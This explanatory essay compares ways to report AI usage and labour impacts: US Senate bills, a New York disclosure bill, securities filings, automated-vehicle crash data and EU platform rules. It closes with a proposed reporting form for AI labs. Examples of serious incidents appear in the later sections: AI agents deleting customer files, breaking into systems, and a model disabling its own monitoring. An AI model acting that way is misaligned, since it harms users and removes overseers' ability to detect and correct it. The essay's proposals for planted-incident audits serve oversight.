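Privacy is a reasonable objection to sending customer records anywhere. However, Title 13, the law that protects Census data, makes it a crime for Census Bureau staff to reveal a business's information, and the Bureau already holds the same firms' payroll data. Labs shouldn't send prompts or conversations, since the Bureau doesn't need them for this work. With those limits, matching records inside an agency seems better than asking labs to guess their customers' industries.

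### The Workforce Transparency Act

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, have introduced a bill for a more cautious form of lab reporting. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would let AI providers and their customers choose to send usage statistics to the Department of Labor. Customers could take part only if they had negotiated contracts covering the use or confidentiality of data, which excludes a shop owner with an ordinary subscription.

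The bill lists four kinds of data, which participants would supply as far as "reasonably feasible":

- how interactions divide among broad activities, such as writing, coding and translation
- the same division by state or metropolitan area
- the same division by adult age group
- how these patterns change over time

Participants would have to combine the data across users or accounts, remove anything that could identify a person, household or employer, and wait until the data were at least 91 days old before submitting them. A first submission could cover the previous two years. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's section-by-section summary (2026) describes regular submissions after that, but the bill's text sets no schedule.

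The Bureau of Labor Statistics would run the system with the Census Bureau. It would combine the submissions, put the results in a public database and summarize them for Congress each year. It couldn't link any figure to a particular company, and nobody could get the original submissions through a freedom of information request.

Outsiders would gain a common set of activity categories. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own, so a reader can't easily tell whether ChatGPT users write more than Claude users or whether the two companies define writing differently. But the bill calls for data on how interactions are distributed and doesn't clearly require totals, so the database could have the same problem as the companies' own shares. The database wouldn't include the number of users, their industries or occupations, or what happened to anyone's job.

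Because participation is voluntary, the results could also change when a company joins or leaves. Suppose one company submits 80 million interactions a day, 20 percent of them about coding, and another submits 20 million, 60 percent of them about coding:

> Both companies: (16 million + 12 million) ÷ 100 million = 28 percent
> First company only: 16 million ÷ 80 million = 20 percent

If the second company dropped out, coding's share would fall by eight points even if no user changed their behavior. The agencies could keep readers from mistaking this for a change in use by publishing a second series limited to companies that took part in both periods. With only two participants, though, each company could subtract its own figures from the published totals to find its rival's.

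Companies could also leave out much of the use that matters most for jobs. The bill excludes information that a provider defines as confidential in its contracts, and forbids submissions that would break a customer's contract. Large employers often negotiate such terms. The database could then consist mostly of consumer chats, which would show little about how banks and insurers use AI. The bill also covers only systems available to consumers or businesses, so a lab would have no reason to report how its staff use an unreleased model.

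The government would have little power to check the figures. The Secretary of Labor could ask a court for an order against a participant that knowingly and willfully misrepresented its data, but the bill provides for no audits or fines. Federal agencies couldn't treat a company less favorably for choosing not to take part.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft support the bill, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). OpenAI's Chan Park praised it as a way to base policy on "evidence rather than speculation". That is welcome, but OpenAI didn't promise to submit anything, and the bill is easy to support because it creates no duties. The four companies would show more commitment by agreeing on common categories now, which doesn't require a law.

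The bill would also set up a working group to publish better labor statistics that combine age and occupation. This part doesn't depend on companies, and it could be more valuable than the database for the dispute about junior workers.

### Asking employers to count the jobs

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Warner, would make employers report directly on AI's effects on jobs, starting with listed companies and federal agencies. According to Workplace Privacy Report (2025), a legal blog, regulators would have 180 days to decide which private companies to add, based on factors such as size and industry. Employers would report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of each quarter's end, and the public would get a compiled report. Representative Steven Horsford has sponsored a House version (2026).

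New York's experience suggests that employers may report very little. Large employers there must notify the state before mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if automation or other new technology contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices over roughly the next year, and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

If 5 percent of those companies had cut jobs because of AI and all of them had said so, the chance of 160 blank boxes would be about 1 in 3,700 (0.95 multiplied by itself 160 times). So either AI rarely caused these layoffs or companies didn't want to admit it, and the form can't show which. Companies that leave the box blank may still tell investors that AI is making them leaner. In support of Warner's other bill, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, claimed that AI-driven layoffs had already put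 more than 100,000 Americans out of work.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would go further by requiring covered businesses to estimate each year how many people they had displaced, hired or decided not to replace "due in full or in part" to AI. They would also describe what they use AI for and how people supervise it. The state would publish totals by sector, location and size of business. Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026) reported that the bill had passed both houses. Three months later, the bill's supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), a local news report. If Hochul signs it before the end of the year, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027.

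The best objection in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, the Business Council of New York State's memo opposing the bill, is that firms can't separate AI's effects from those of restructuring and market changes. Suppose a company lays off 100 people after losing a large customer, and its managers think they would have kept 10 of them if AI hadn't taken over some of the work. The phrase "in part" could justify reporting either 10 or 100. If the company dismissed everyone in one decision, even an honest manager might not know which number to report.

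The council's objection about trade secrets is less convincing, because the state would publish combined figures. The council also objects to the penalties, but the bill requires only estimates, and the state would fine businesses for failing to report, not for inaccurate estimates. The fine is at most $500 a day, and the state can waive it if the business files within 90 days of a warning.

The burden on firms is harder to judge because the council doesn't estimate it. If 20,000 businesses each spent 20 hours a year on the report, they would spend 400,000 hours producing numbers that nobody could verify. Kertai, at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, prefers to expand existing surveys, and argues in *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* (2026) that AI usually changes people's tasks before it changes how many people are employed, so a count of layoffs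 comes too late and misses most of the changes. Employees also use AI that their employers haven't provided, which is a reason to survey workers as well.

That argument is persuasive for questions about cause. Only about one business in ten answers the Census Bureau's survey, but a legal duty to report wouldn't give employers knowledge they don't have. If lawmakers want compulsory reports, they should ask for facts, such as how many people a firm employs in each occupation and how many of them have access to AI. Researchers could then look for an effect themselves.

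### What listed companies tell investors

Securities filings have a stronger check on accuracy because auditors examine the accounts and investors can sue over misleading statements. But US reporting rules center on revenue. In *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragons* (2021), Strauss and colleagues argued that this lets big technology companies reveal little about free products, even those with a huge number of users. They proposed that companies report operating figures, such as user numbers, for their largest products, whether or not those products make money.

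The same idea would work for AI. Google could report how many people use Gemini without paying, and Amazon could separate spending on AI data centers from spending on warehouses. A rule could require every company to report its AI revenue before and after its partners take their share, which would have prevented the $20 billion confusion over OpenAI.

These rules would apply only to companies that sell shares to the public, and some labs don't. Investors also care about a narrower set of facts than everyone else. A company has to tell investors about a risk that could seriously damage its business, but many small harms to other people might never affect its share price.

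### Crashes and miles

Regulators have faced a similar problem with driverless cars. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes the reports. It doesn't require companies to report how many miles these vehicles drive. California collects some mileage data, but for national totals, outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to publish.

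Waymo, the largest US operator, publishes its miles. To see how miles and crash reports combine, suppose a company's cars have driven 200 million miles and had 160 injury crashes, while comparable human drivers have four per million miles:

> The company's rate: 160 crashes ÷ 200 million miles = 0.8 per million miles
> Compared with human drivers: 1 − (0.8 ÷ 4) = 80 percent fewer

Without the mileage, outsiders would have only the 160 crashes. A rival with 20 crashes would look far safer, even if it had driven just 10 million miles and its rate of 2 crashes per million miles was two and a half times the first company's. The first company could still announce the 80 percent figure without the crash reports, but nobody else could count the crashes used to calculate it.

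The comparison also needs a fair rate for human drivers, who often don't report minor crashes and may drive on different roads. Even with good data, 200 million miles are far too few to measure the cars' effect on deaths precisely. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect two or three deaths if humans drove 200 million miles, and a count that small can easily double or fall to one by chance.

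AI incidents are harder to count than car crashes. Other drivers, passengers and police see a crash, and the car is usually still there afterward. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files or gets into a system it shouldn't, the lab may be the only one that can tell what happened. Reports to a regulator therefore need a check that doesn't depend on witnesses.

### Europe's rules for large platforms

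The European Union has gone further than the US in letting researchers see companies' data. Its Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a researcher can apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. The regulator checks the researcher's independence, funding and data security, then sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to object, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to answer the question.

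Unlike in OpenAI's and Anthropic's research programs, a regulator chooses the researchers here, and it can require the platform to cooperate even with a hostile critic. The researcher must make the results public without charge. If the platform objects that the data would reveal trade secrets, the two sides discuss safer data instead of ending the project.

Enforcement of the law can be slow, however. The European Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Research projects must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections and public health. A study of ChatGPT and junior hiring probably wouldn't qualify, even if the law covered the whole product.

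The act has nevertheless produced one useful AI statistic. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly EU users every six months, to show whether they have reached the threshold. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025. A short legal definition and a regular deadline were enough to produce a number that outsiders would otherwise have had to estimate.

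### A short form for labs

A reporting form for AI labs could combine the best parts of these systems. It could apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold California already uses for its main AI safety duties, and cover four things.

| Field | A question it would settle | Who receives it | Delay | Check on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly active users by country | Did ChatGPT's users in Brazil double in 2027? | The public | 45 days after each quarter | An auditor tests for duplicate and automated accounts |
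| Tokens and hours of use, by sector and country | Did American law firms use more AI than in the previous year? | A statistical agency, which publishes combined totals | Six months | The agency compares use with bills and matched business records |
| Share of computing used internally | Does a lab use most of its computing power for its own work? | A regulator, with a broad range for the public | Six months | An auditor compares computer logs with the number of chips |
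| Serious incidents and total use | Did AI agents break into more systems per million hours? | A safety regulator, which publishes both numbers | 15 days for each incident, three months for totals | An auditor plants test incidents |

**Active users** would be the easiest field to introduce because labs already count their users, and several announce the total when they choose to. The main danger is that labs would include people who hardly use AI. For example, a company could add an assistant to its phone software and count everyone whose phone starts it automatically. The form should define an active user as someone who gave the model at least one instruction during the month.

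Definitions will still become outdated, so whenever a lab changes one, it should report one quarter's figures under both the old and new definitions. Suppose a lab has 200 million users that quarter under the old definition and 260 million under the new one. If the next quarter's figure is 286 million, readers can see that the number of users grew by 10 percent (286 ÷ 260), not 43 percent. With this rule, the objections to publishing user counts are weak, because the counts reveal no individual's behavior and a 45-day delay leaves competitors with little they couldn't get from a market research firm.

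**Use by sector and country** would be more valuable and more sensitive. The form includes both tokens and hours because either can mislead alone. Token counts rise when models reason at greater length, and hours fall when models get faster. Hours should mean the time the model spends working, since a lab can't tell how long the user was paying attention.

Trade secrets are a serious concern, because rivals would want to know which industries buy from a lab. Combining several labs' figures would hide most of that information, provided at least three labs take part and none dominates. The agency would also have to withhold figures for small categories. If one company accounts for 90 percent of mining's AI use in Chile, a figure for Chilean mining would largely reveal that company's use. Very detailed tables would therefore have many blanks, as the Census Bureau's state tables already do.

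These objections shouldn't rule out reporting national totals and figures for about 20 broad sectors, though they would rule out most smaller categories. The workload also looks reasonable. If ten labs each spent 2,000 hours a quarter on the whole form, they would spend 80,000 hours a year, a fifth of the total in the New York example. Most of the figures would come from meters that labs already use for billing.

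Knowing **the share of computing a lab uses internally** would help outsiders judge how far AI research is being automated and how much the lab is holding back for itself. Labs have more reason to protect this figure than any other, because a sudden increase could reveal that a big training run had begun, and a rival could change its plans in response. The regulator should get the exact figure and the public a range, such as 50 to 75 percent. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its own allocation, so such disclosure is at least possible.

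Labs could manipulate this number by relabeling work. For example, a lab could count training a new model on customers' conversations as either customer use or internal work. The auditor can limit this by requiring the categories to add up to the lab's total chip-hours. A lab with a million chips has about 2.19 billion chip-hours in a quarter. If it reports 0.9 billion for customers and 0.6 billion for internal work, it has to explain the other 0.69 billion, which might be idle machines, repairs or work it prefers not to disclose. The objections probably rule out publishing a precise figure, but they don't rule out publishing a range.

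Labs should report the number of **serious incidents** and the amount of use separately, so that outsiders can calculate the rate. If a lab published only the rate, it could lower it by adding millions of hours of harmless background use. Suppose incidents involving agents rise from 20 to 30 while total use grows from 1 million to 2 million hours. The overall rate falls from 20 to 15 per million hours. But if agents were used for 100,000 hours in both periods and all the growth came from simple chat, the rate for agents rose by half. The form should list agents separately from chat.

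A requirement to report incidents gives labs a reason not to find them. A lab that watches its models closely will record more incidents than a careless one, and may therefore look worse. Having auditors check random conversations won't solve this, because serious incidents are too rare. An auditor who read 3,000 conversations and found no serious incidents could conclude only that their rate was probably below 1 in 1,000.

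Planted tests would work better. The auditor could arrange 50 realistic incidents without telling the monitoring team, then count how many the lab reported on the regulator's form. If it reported 40, outsiders would know that the lab catches about 80 percent of incidents like those. If another lab caught only ten, they could be more suspicious when it reported few real incidents. The test would be less informative about incidents that nobody had thought to plant.

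"Serious" needs a narrow definition, at least at first. In most cases, two reviewers could agree on whether an incident involved unauthorized access to a real system, a death, or a model disabling its own monitoring. "Harmful advice" is too vague for that, and a lab could move cases in or out of the category until the total looked right. A short list of events would miss a lot of harm, but an annual count of those events could settle a forecasting question. Regulators could add to the list as they learned which definitions worked.
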